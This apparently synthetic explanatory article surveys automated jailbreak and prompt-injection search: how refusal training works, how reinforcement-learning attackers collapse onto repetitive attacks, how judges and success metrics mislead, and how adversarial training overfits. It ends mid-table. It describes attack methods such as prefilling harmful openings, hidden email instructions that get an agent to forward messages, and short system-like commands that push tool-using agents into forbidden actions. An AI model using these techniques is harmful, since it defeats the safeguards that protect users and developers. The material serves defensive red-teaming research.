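# Reward-driven attack search against safety-trained language models, and overfitting to known attacks

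## How refusal is trained and how attacks on it are scored

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of writing that includes material on weapons, fraud and malicious software. After pretraining alone, a model will often answer a harmful request as readily as a harmless one, so developers train it further to decline harmful requests. This is called refusal training. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what its developers trained it to refuse.

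People find jailbreaks by hand, but since 2022 researchers have also used programs to search for them. The program, called the attacker, sends inputs to the model being tested, called the target. It receives a score for each reply and uses the scores to produce better inputs. Developers can then use adversarial training, which adds the successful attacks to the training data, paired with the responses the model should have given. The retrained model often resists those attacks but fails when someone runs the search again.

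### What refusal training changes

The simplest method is imitation. Developers mix ordinary requests and good answers with harmful requests and refusals, and train the model to reproduce the answers. As *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets it out, training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the example answer, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to that token given everything before it. In words, the training adjusts the model's weights until each next token of the example answer becomes probable. It does not take much. The same paper cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the mix and the model then responded safely to about 95% of harmful prompts.

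The other common method uses rewards: the model writes its own answers, people (or a model trained on people's preferences) score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate scoring model and trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

Either way, training changes a set of probabilities. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) expresses refusal training as two constraints, requiring the probability of a refusal to be high for every unsafe prompt and low for every safe one. Both constrain how likely the model is to refuse, not what it knows. The second is meant to counter over-refusal, since safety training tends to make models refuse harmless requests too.

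*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the safety-trained versions of two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with their pretrained versions on 330 harmful instructions. The pretrained Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When the researchers forced its reply to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%, which made it nearly as safe as the safety-trained model. They also compared the two versions' probabilities token by token along harmful answers, and found a large difference over the first few tokens and a small one afterwards. When they started the safety-trained models' replies with a short stretch of a harmful answer, the harmful rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

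Their explanation is that nothing in the training teaches the model to refuse beyond the opening of its answer. People who write example answers do not write ones that begin to comply and then stop. Under reward training, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalised for what it would write after one.

These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and the weakness has a known remedy, which is to train on responses that start to comply with a harmful request and then refuse. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) found that imitation training on such examples affected deeper token positions, while preference methods still mainly affected the opening tokens. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) attributes the same weakness to most methods then in use. The measurement requires the weights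 of both the pretrained and the finished model, so outsiders cannot repeat it on the closed models of 2026. How deep those models' refusals go remains an open question.

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) also found direct evidence that the refused material stays in the model. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, they fed open models a neutral sentence about a country or an occupation, recorded the internal activations, and fitted a linear regression to predict the number the model would give, once jailbroken, to a question it normally refused. For one such question, the average IQ of a country, the correlation between the predicted and jailbroken answers exceeded 0.8 across models. Regressions fitted on a pretrained model sometimes worked on its safety-trained version too, which is expected if the training left the underlying representation unchanged. The questions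 concerned contested statistics about groups, so the result may not extend to, say, a chemical procedure, and the regressions did worse for some subjects and for the smaller models.

A cruder experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, 100 times each, at an ordinary randomness setting. The stricter of their automatic evaluators had found no harmful answers in their main benchmark, which sent each request once, but after 100 repetitions it found at least one for half of the requests. They call this "probabilistic suppression", which seems accurate, although the evaluator had not been checked against human labels and picking the worst of 100 answers magnifies its errors.

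### The search loop

If refusal is probabilistic, the attacker's task is to find an input that makes it unlikely. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that underlies most such attacks. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, the target model responds, and a judge scores the responses. The judge may be a classifier, another language model or a fixed rule. The attacker then selects the best-scoring candidates, updates whatever produces the next batch, and repeats the process.

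How much the attacker learns from each round depends on its access to the target. With the weights, it can compute gradients, which show the direction in which each small change to the input would move the score. With output probabilities only, it can still detect progress when the visible reply doesn't change, such as a refusal becoming 90% likely instead of 99%. With text alone, it can tell only that the model refused, and it depends on the judge for any finer grading. Outside users of a commercial model mostly have text alone, while its developer has all three kinds of access.

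Gradient-guided search uses the model's weights to choose which tokens to swap. The best-known version, greedy coordinate gradient, tunes a string of only twenty tokens, which Nasr and colleagues report takes 500 steps of 512 queries each. It usually maximizes a proxy, the probability that the reply opens by agreeing. Qi and colleagues point out that this proxy works so well because refusal training is concentrated in the opening. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods still unreliable for language models, because text is discrete and a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect.

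Evolutionary search needs no gradients. It keeps a population of texts, alters the best and drops the worst, and a language model now usually writes the alterations. Tree search is similar, but it branches out from promising candidates and prunes the rest. In reinforcement learning, the attacker is a language model whose weights are updated to make inputs that earned a high reward more probable, so it retains what it has learned when it moves to the next target. People also refine attacks by hand, using judgement instead of a numerical score, and in 2025 Nasr and colleagues found that they still outperformed the automated methods.

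The same loop can search for two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer's rules. In a prompt injection, a third party works against the user by hiding an instruction in material that the model reads during a task. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) gives the example of an email with hidden text that asks for a month of internal messages. When the user asks the model to summarise the inbox, it reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. Forwarding messages is harmless when the user wants it done, so the model cannot defend itself by recognising harmful topics and has to keep track of whose instruction it is following. Success is easier to establish than for a jailbreak, because a short program can check whether the messages were sent.

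### What the judge counts as a success

Jailbreaks offer no such check, since someone has to decide whether a reply really gives harmful help. The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three open models, with 50 requests each. One attack translated requests into languages that are rare in training data. Under a keyword rule, which counts a success whenever the reply contains none of a list of refusal phrases, it succeeded in 144 of 150 cases, or 96.0%, and ranked first. Under a language model following the StrongREJECT scoring guide it succeeded in 4 of 150, or 2.7%, and ranked last. The guide gives each reply the score

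$$(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ are ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing the reply is. The study counted anything above 0.5 as a success. When the experimenters read the final replies of one model, Vicuna, they found that 31 of 50 had simply translated the request back into English. No refusal phrase, and no help either.

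Even a judge with a respectable error rate can distort a comparison. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected reported rate as

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of successful attacks that the judge labels as successes, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successes. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The reported rates are 60% and 46% because the judge's errors are mostly false positives on the first system and mostly missed successes on the second.

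The problem is worse in an attack search, because the judge supplies the reward. A search that maximises a judge's score will find replies that fool the judge as well as real failures of the target. Nasr and colleagues warn of this and checked their successes by hand. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Nicola Franco, Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) used one scorer to steer the search and a separate panel of five models from five companies to confirm the results, with at least four votes required. The panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of apparent successes, depending on the attack and the target. A success rate taken directly from the steering scorer is therefore hard to interpret.

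### Success per attempt and per scenario

An attack success rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per scenario. Anthropic reports both in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026). The attempt-level rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. The scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, where a scenario is one task paired with one attacker goal. In the coding test, the attacker made 200 prompt injection attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Claude Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning on, 7.03% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 23 of the 40 scenarios.

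A simple formula is supposed to connect the two. If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 1\%$, the chance that at least one of 90 attempts succeeds is about 60%, as Nguyen and colleagues calculate. This chance is higher only because the attacker tries more times, without any improvement in the attack itself.

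Measured success rates are well below what the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections broke through Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. The table compares these figures and Anthropic's coding results (both with extended reasoning) with the rates expected if attempts were independent.

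| Target | Success of one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 200 | over 99.9% | 57.5% |
| Sonnet 5, coding | 0.31% | 200 | 46% | 17.5% |

The main reason is probably that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose attacks succeed one time in ten on half the scenarios and never on the other half. The average success rate per attempt is 5%, so the formula predicts 99.4% success after 100 attempts, but the true figure can never exceed 50%. A failed attempt is evidence that the scenario is hard, so the next attempt is more likely to fail too. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this on jailbreak data for 159 harmful prompts. The formula held for each prompt individually. Averaged over prompts,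 success rose far more slowly for most models, with the negative logarithm of the average rate falling roughly as a power of $k$, because a few prompts had such a small chance of success per attempt that thousands of attempts on them failed.

Attempts on the same scenario can also depend on one another. An attacker may read the target's last refusal and rewrite its input to try to improve the next attempt. In Franco's tests, most successes came within one or two such rewrites, and further ones added little. Attempts can also be near-copies. In one experiment in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), the target ran with its sampling randomness off, so a hundred attempts were nearly identical. The experimenters had to turn the randomness on and rerun everything. They recommend routinely counting the distinct responses.

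All this makes success rates from different papers treacherous to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues take apart a published contest in which one attack scored 89% and its rival 31% on the same model. The winner had the best of 392 responses per request, the loser a single response. They also asked Llama 2 plain, undisguised requests 50 times each, at a very high randomness setting, and got at least one success for 83% of them, not far from the 88% reported elsewhere for the best purpose-built attack on the same set. (Many of those requests were, by their own reading, hardly harmful, which flatters both numbers.)

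The attempt-level and scenario-level rates can move in opposite directions. In Anthropic's computer-use test, extra safeguards around the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 cut the attempt-level rate from 12.0% to 6.21%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 6 to 9 of 14. With so few scenarios, that may be chance. Still, a developer who published only one of these figures would report either an improvement or a setback, depending on which one it chose.

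### Old attacks and new searches

A static test replays a fixed set of previously collected attacks. An adaptive attack runs a new search against the defence being tested and uses the defence's responses to guide it. Static tests need few resources and are easy to repeat, and much of the published evidence for defences comes from them.

Franco's study found a large gap between fixed and adaptive attacks on recent models. Fixed disguises, such as encodings and stock role-play, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. Adaptive tree search succeeded on 8.52% and 5.02% of the same 7,826 harmful requests. These rates are not directly comparable, because each tree search counted as one attempt despite using many queries, while the six fixed disguises tried on each request counted as six attempts. But even if every fixed-disguise success had been on a different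 request, those attacks would have succeeded on only about 1% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5. The most likely explanation is that developers have trained against disguises that have been public for years, though the study could not test this.

Some tests use an attacker that is only partly adapted to the model being tested. In Anthropic's coding test, the attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios, but against an earlier set of models that included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and not Sonnet 5. It succeeded in 12.71% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.31% against Sonnet 5. An unknown part of that difference comes from the attacker's unfamiliarity with Sonnet 5, which is why Anthropic says the two results are not directly comparable.

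Nasr and colleagues use adaptive tests to find out whether a defence works at all, so they give the attacker ample computing power and knowledge of the defence's design, as computer security researchers have long done. Such tests can overstate how often attacks will succeed in practice. Anthropic describes its own set-up as deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually do not know the deployment they are attacking and risk detection with every repeated attempt.

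The second concern bears on adversarial training. A model trained on the attacks found so far may have learned to recognise those attacks, down to their wording. It may have learned to recognise the underlying harmful request, whatever the disguise. Or it may have become quicker to refuse anything unusual, so that it also refuses more harmless requests. The training loss falls in all three cases, and the model does equally well on a static test built from similar attacks. Telling the first case from the second requires a new attack search, and detecting the third requires a test on harmless requests.

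Nasr and colleagues expect a model to overfit to known attacks wherever the training attacks were fixed in advance, because image classifiers trained that way repeatedly failed against new attacks. The classifiers became meaningfully robust only when the attack search ran inside the training loop, so that the defender minimised the same loss the attacker was maximising. Even then, they were robust only to the kind of attack that the search could produce.

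## DeepMind's 2022 experiment: an attacker trained by reward, and why it repeated itself

In February 2022, DeepMind researchers published an experiment in which one language model searched for questions that would make another reply offensively. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of producing the questions. (Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it.) Reinforcement learning was the most effective. At its strongest setting, more than 40% of its questions drew an offensive reply. It was also the most repetitive, and 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible".

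### Four ways to write a question

The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher had only been pretrained, and the chatbot's politeness came from a hand-written prompt placed before each conversation. This made it a much easier target than a model with refusal training. The attacker was also Gopher, with a different prompt. To detect offensive replies, the researchers trained a smaller version of Gopher on conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots. A reply counted as offensive if this classifier gave it at least a 50% probability of being offensive.

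The simplest method gave the attacker the beginning of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue. It wrote 500,000 different questions this way, and 18,444 of them drew offensive replies. The few-shot method added five of these questions to the list as examples, strongly favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. For the supervised method, the researchers trained the attacker to imitate the successful questions, using only one pass through them to preserve variety.

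Reinforcement learning started from this supervised attacker. The reward for each question was $-\log(1-c)$, where $c$ is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive. This reward is 0.69 at $c=0.5$ and 4.6 at $c=0.99$, so questions earned far more when the judge gave a very high probability that the reply was offensive. The researchers also penalised the attacker for drifting from its starting point, to stop it from collapsing onto a single question. They tried three values of the penalty's weight, $\alpha$.

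| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a list | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| List with examples | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
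| Paid people | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

Self-BLEU measures how much each question overlaps in wording with the others, so a high score means repetition. With the strongest penalty, the trained attacker did about as well as paid people on success and variety. Lowering the penalty from 0.4 to 0.3 tripled the success rate but cut the share of unique word sequences by more than half.

The last step, from 0.35 to 0.3, did not make the questions more offensive. The judge rated 19.5% of them offensive before it and 18.9% after. The attacker had found an innocent-looking question, about what someone would do if they were invisible, that the chatbot tended to answer badly. This is a real flaw, but a developer needs to find it only once.

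### The objective and its optimum

Some of this repetition follows directly from what the attacker was trained to maximise. In a general form that Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, also use, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the attacker's probability distribution over attacks, $r(x)$ is the average reward of attack $x$, and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as $\pi$ gives more probability to texts that are unlikely under $\pi_0$. $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Perez and colleagues weighted the two terms by $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, which is equivalent to $\beta=\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, or between 0.43 and 0.67.

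The best possible attacker under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for $r(x)$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative, so $J$ is highest when $\pi=\pi^*$.

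Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write two kinds of attack, one with reward 0.9 and the other with reward 0.8. At the optimum, the ratio of the first kind to the second is $e^{0.1/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$ that is about 2.7 to 1, so the weaker kind still makes up about a quarter of the output. At $\beta=0.02$ it is about 148 to 1, so the weaker kind makes up less than 1% of the output, although it works almost as well.

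The optimal attacker also depends on how often the starting model writes each kind of attack. Suppose a third kind always works, with a reward of 1, but the starting model writes it a million times less often than the kind with reward 0.8. Even at $\beta=0.02$, the optimal attacker would write it only once for every 45 attacks with reward 0.8. At $\beta=0.1$, it would do so once for every 135,000 or so. A strong penalty preserves the variety the starting model had, but it also keeps the attacker from using methods that the starting model hardly ever produced. A weak penalty lets the attacker move further from the starting model, but then it concentrates on whatever scores best.

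In practice, training can narrow the range of attacks further than this optimum does. If two kinds of attack have the same reward, the optimum keeps them in their original proportions. But training works from a limited sample of attempts, so one kind may happen to succeed more often early on. The update then makes that kind more common, which gives it more chances to earn reward in the next sample. A kind that has dropped out of the samples earns no reward, however well it would have worked. Hong and colleagues similarly conjecture that the attacker repeats itself because training reinforces a few effective attacks once it finds them, and the objective doesn't reward finding new ones. This narrowing is usually called mode collapse.

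### Learning from a group of attempts

Perez and colleagues used a form of reinforcement learning that also trains the attacker to predict the reward it will get, and then reinforces attacks that do better than predicted. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, needs no such prediction. The attacker writes several attacks for the same goal, and the algorithm compares each one with the group's average. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, gives the formula for attack $i$ as

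$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\eta}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward, $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation, and $\eta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training then raises the probability of each token in attacks with a positive $A_i$ and lowers it in attacks with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can usefully push a token, and a penalty again discourages drift from the starting model.

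In Tava's experiment, each group had 16 attacks, and the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. If one attack in a group succeeds, it gets an $A_i$ of about 3.9 and each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26. If 15 succeed, each success gets about 0.26 and the single failure gets about −3.9. The algorithm therefore strongly reinforces the few attacks that work early in training, when success is rare. Later, when most attacks work, it mainly penalizes the few that fail.

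This may be how narrowing happens. In one version of the experiment, the target never changed, as in DeepMind's. After 12 rounds of training, the average distance between attacks on the same request (measured on numerical representations of their meaning) had halved. In the last four of 24 rounds, 80% to 92% of attacks began with the same four words. The attacker had largely abandoned other methods, even though attacks without the common opening still succeeded 47% of the time over the last six rounds, compared with 60% for attacks with it.

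Tava set the drift penalty at only 0.005. The formula for the optimum applies only loosely here, because GRPO rescales the rewards, but it implies that with this penalty a reward difference of 0.13 would eliminate the weaker attacks. The observed narrowing is therefore not evidence that the attacker narrowed further than the optimum would.

From the first update, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general, which fits the idea that rewarding success alone drives the narrowing. Halving the learning rate and retraining the target each slowed the narrowing, but neither prevented it. The study had one run per condition and did not directly measure whether the updates made successful attacks more likely, so the causal explanation is still a hypothesis.

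### When every attempt fails

The same formula creates a different problem against a strong target. If all 16 attacks fail, every reward equals the average, every $A_i$ is zero, and the group teaches the attacker nothing. The attacks may have differed greatly in how close they came, but a reward of 0 or 1 does not record that. (A group in which every attack succeeds is equally useless.)

This is called a sparse reward, and the problem gets worse quickly as targets improve. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, about 15% of groups contain at least one success. At 0.1%, fewer than 2% do, so the attacker uses almost all its computing power on groups it cannot learn from.

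In *Auto-RT* (ICLR 2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues get a denser reward by using a deliberately weakened copy of the target. They train the copy on harmful answers and send every attack to both models. An attack earns 0 if neither model gives a harmful reply, 1 if only the weakened copy does, and 2 if both do. Attacks that fail against the real target can earn different rewards, so the attacker can improve against the copy before it succeeds against the original.

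This helps only if the copy's weaknesses indicate where the target is weak. A copy too similar to the target fails just as rarely, so it adds little information. One that is too damaged may fail on attacks unrelated to the target's weaknesses, and may even become unable to answer some requests harmfully. To decide how much to weaken the copy, the researchers make a series of progressively weaker copies and look for reversals, where one copy gives a harmful reply and a supposedly weaker one does not. They use the last copy before reversals become common.

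The method also discards some attacks before they reach the target, which saves effort. The attacker proposes a general strategy, and a second model applies it to a harmful request. If the strategy resembles earlier ones, or the rewritten request has lost its original meaning, the attacker gets a penalty and the attempt ends.

In the *Auto-RT* preprint, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this on 16 open models, using an older training algorithm than GRPO. They measured the success rate of each attacker's 100 best strategies on harmful requests it had not trained on. The average over the 16 models rose from 21.8% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 38.4% with Auto-RT. (The ICLR abstract gives the gain as "up to 16.63%", but in the preprint's results that number is the average gain in percentage points, and some gains are much larger.) Against Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, ordinary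 reinforcement learning reached 6.2%. Adding the weakened copy raised this to 25.3%, and adding early stopping as well raised it to 48.2%. Against Gemma 2 9B there was no gain.

Outsiders cannot retrain a model whose weights are secret. To imitate that situation, the researchers weakened two models of about 70 billion parameters by putting harmful examples in their input instead of retraining them. The attack success rate against Llama 3 70B rose from 5.0% to 14.9%, so the method does not require the target's weights.

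### Paying for variety

A denser reward helps the attacker find an attack that works, but does not by itself stop it from repeating that attack. Auto-RT borrows its penalty for repeated strategies from Hong and colleagues, who add two kinds of bonus to the attacker's reward. One is for randomness in what the attacker writes, and the other is for novelty, which is larger the less an attack resembles the attacker's previous ones in wording or meaning.

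The novelty bonus for an attack shrinks as the attacker repeats it. In the earlier example, an attacker that keeps using the attack with reward 0.9 will eventually get a higher total reward from the attack with reward 0.8, if the bonus is large enough. The randomness bonus doesn't depend on past attacks, so an attacker can keep collecting it by choosing at random among the same few attacks. When Hong and colleagues added the randomness bonus alone, it slightly increased variety of meaning but not variety of wording. The novelty bonuses increased both.

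Their attacker was a version of GPT-2 with only 137 million parameters. Against another copy of GPT-2, the novelty bonuses increased variety without reducing the share of attacks that worked. Against two models trained to follow instructions, they increased both variety and the success rate, probably because successful attacks were harder to find there and the extra exploration helped. Raising $\beta$ gave more variety but fewer successes, and no value they tried matched the bonuses on both measures. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the attacker's choice of words more random, did not match them either.

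Hong and colleagues also report 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama 2 7B Chat, a safety-trained model that had produced none in its developer's own test. That number deserves little weight because at least some of the 196 successes were classifier errors. In one published example, the classifier gave a 94% probability of toxicity to a reply telling the user that a language model cannot become a doctor. The novelty bonuses also need tuning, because if they are too large, the attacker learns to produce novel prompts at the expense of successful ones.

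Another remedy is to change the training goal. In *Learning diverse attacks*, Lee and colleagues train the attacker to produce attacks in proportion to their reward, using a method called a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. In the simplest version, if the only two attacks had rewards 0.9 and 0.8, they would make up 53% and 47% of the attacker's output. The optimum described earlier is also a proportional distribution, but it uses $\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$ in place of the plain reward. If a GFlowNet used that expression too, the choice of $\beta$ would matter just as much.

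The main difference is in how training reaches that result. A GFlowNet's loss rises when an attack is either too common or too rare for its reward, so training corrects overproduction directly. But the GFlowNet still learns only from the attacks it samples. According to *Active Attacks*, which retrains the target model to push the attacker towards new attacks, diversity-seeking methods often collapse too, because they explore less elsewhere once they find high-reward prompts.

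### Short commands against tool-using agents

In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) found similar behaviour in a very different setting, so DeepMind's result may not have been peculiar to an old chatbot with an unreliable judge. Their target was an agent, a language model that can use tools such as email and banking software. The attacker had no tools and could only talk to the agent. The attacker succeeded if the agent carried out a forbidden action, which a program could check.

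To deal with the sparse reward, the researchers trained the attacker on 70 tasks at which it already succeeded 6% to 20% of the time before training. They alternated between an ordinary agent and one instructed to be vigilant, and a judge gave partial credit for coherent attempts. Without the partial credit, final success was 58.5% instead of 67.0%.

The tests used 41 harder tasks that the attacker had not seen. Its success rate rose from 1.7% before training to 67.0% after. On the tasks it solved, the attacker needed an average of 1.3 attempts after training, compared with 52.3 before training.

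The attacker settled on short commands that resembled system instructions, although the researchers had expected it to learn elaborate persuasion. Separate training runs found variants of the same approach. Attackers allowed three turns of conversation did hardly better than those limited to one (peak success during training was 77.4% and 73.1%, respectively), and single-turn attacks stayed at around 70 tokens even when the length limit was much higher. The researchers did not measure variety as Perez and colleagues did, so the comparison is based on the researchers' own reading of the attacks.

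The trained attacker also worked on some models it had not been trained against. Its success rate was 57.8% against DeepSeek V3.1 and 56.0% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, up from 9.5% and 28.3% before training. Against three others, training made it worse. Success fell from 3.3% to 1.0% on Llama 4 Maverick, from 2.6% to 0.3% on GPT-5 Nano and from 1.2% to zero on Claude 3 Haiku. The last two refused at least 99% of the time. Most likely, training had narrowed the attacker's varied attempts to one style, which these models happened to resist. A near-zero success rate from an attacker with only one style is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

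### Training a defence on repetitive attacks

Perez and colleagues did not retrain their chatbot, so they could not rerun the search on a repaired version. They suggested removing offensive material from the training data (one joke appeared there 546 times), blocking phrases that often occurred in bad replies, and training the chatbot to make those replies less likely. They also proposed training the attacker and the chatbot together.

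The attacker with the highest success rate is not necessarily the best source of training data. About 423 of every 1,000 questions from DeepMind's most successful attacker drew offensive replies. If "invisible" was as common among those 423 as among the attacker's questions overall, about 330 of them contained the word, leaving 93 to cover every other weakness. If the chatbot had been trained on these questions, it could have eliminated most of its training loss by learning to be careful about invisibility. Generating questions by continuing a list produces only 37 failures per 1,000, but they are much more varied, and producing more takes only more computing time.

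Something close to this happened in Tava's experiment. In the version where the target was retrained after every second round, each update used at most 64 successful attacks. The share of these attacks that presented the request as a hypothetical rose from 16% to 56% over the first six updates. From the eighth update onwards, the target preferred the right response in all of the last 20 training pairs. Yet 57% to 65% of new attacks still succeeded in the final four rounds, so perfect performance on the training pairs did not show that the target was secure. Each update lasted only about 12 steps, and longer training might have done better.

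Training against one kind of attack may not help with a related kind either. Nellessen and Kachman tried their attacker on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to resist prompt injection, and it succeeded 39.2% of the time, compared with 11.5% on the original Llama. They suggest that the specialised training weakened the model's more general caution. The test was somewhat unfair to the defence, which relies on untrusted text arriving through a separate channel that they did not use. Even before the attacker was trained, it succeeded more often on Meta-SecAlign (8.0%) than on the original Llama (0.6%), so the difference does not depend on the attacker's learned style.

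The Auto-RT preprint has the most direct evidence on what happens when a repetitive attacker searches again. The researchers built defences against the strategies that each attacker found first, then let it attack again. On Vicuna 7B, an open chatbot, the success rate of an attacker trained to imitate its own successes fell from 36.9% to 5.2%. The rate fell from 32.0% to 20.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and only from 56.4% to 46.8% for Auto-RT. The imitating attacker's strategies were the least varied and Auto-RT's the most. A developer who tested the defence only with the imitating attacker would have concluded that it stopped most attacks.

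## OpenAI's 2024 attacker: separate goals, automatic graders and rewards for new tactics

Varied attacks make better training data than repetitive ones, but an attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat a few attacks that work, a problem called mode collapse. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, tried to avoid this by separating the choice of goals from the attacks themselves. A language model first writes a long list of attack goals, and a separately trained attacker then tries to achieve them, so the variety of goals doesn't depend on what the attacker happens to explore.

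OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes the resulting attacks as useful for both training and testing models, but the experiments covered only the attacker. The researchers did not retrain the target and search again.

### A grader for every goal

Each goal comes with an instruction for the attacker and a criterion for success. For example, if the instruction is to make the target persuade the user to exercise every day, the attack succeeds if the reply urges daily exercise. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the prompt injection goals from a few examples. For jailbreaks, a language model converted harmful requests from a public Anthropic dataset into goals.

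A grader turns the criterion into a yes/no question about the target's reply, and the reward is the probability that a language model assigns to "yes". OpenAI calls this a rule-based reward. It is most useful for prompt injection, where no general classifier of bad replies would work, but a grader can check, for example, whether the reply contains the link named in the goal.

The researchers also give the attacker an example attack for its goal, usually an ineffective one, and reward it more if its own attack resembles the example. They measure resemblance by the cosine similarity of embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning. Because the examples differ from goal to goal, an attacker that writes the same text every time gets less reward.

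### Rewarding a change of tactic

Attacks with different goals can share one tactic, such as asking for a satirical article. The researchers therefore gave the attacker five attempts at each goal during training, told it after each attempt whether it had succeeded, and rewarded later attempts for differing from earlier ones.

Ordinary similarity between embeddings mixes up an attack's subject with its tactic. To separate them, the method takes the embeddings of all the example attacks in a training batch and finds the subspace they span. If the columns of $Q$ are a basis for that subspace, the part of attack $p$'s embedding $\phi(p)$ that lies outside it is

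$$\phi_{\text{style}}(p)=\phi(p)-\phi(p)P,\qquad P=Q(Q^{\top}Q)^{-1}Q^{\top}$$

The diversity reward for attempt $T$ is then

$$R_{\text{div}}=1-\max_{t<T}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(p_t),\phi_{\text{style}}(p_T)\big)$$

Because the reward uses the maximum similarity to earlier attempts, a new attempt has to differ from all of them. An attacker that alternates between two tactics gets little reward from the third attempt onwards. The projection separates style from subject only approximately, because the examples have a style of their own, which it removes along with the subject.

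The full reward multiplies the scores for success, resemblance to the example, diversity and length. Without the length score, the attacker could raise its diversity score by padding attacks with arbitrary text. Multiplying the scores discourages the attacker from neglecting any of them, because a single score near zero pulls down the whole reward.

### What variety cost

The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the attackers were models with no safety training, about the size of GPT-3.5. The researchers trained each method three times and gave it ten attempts at each unseen goal (654 goals for jailbreaks and 1,102 for prompt injection). They trained the injection attackers on web pages and tested them on data returned by other software.

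The table shows average success per attempt, with diversity measured on the style part of the embeddings. Higher numbers mean more variety.

| Attacker | Jailbreak success | Jailbreak style diversity | Injection success | Injection style diversity |
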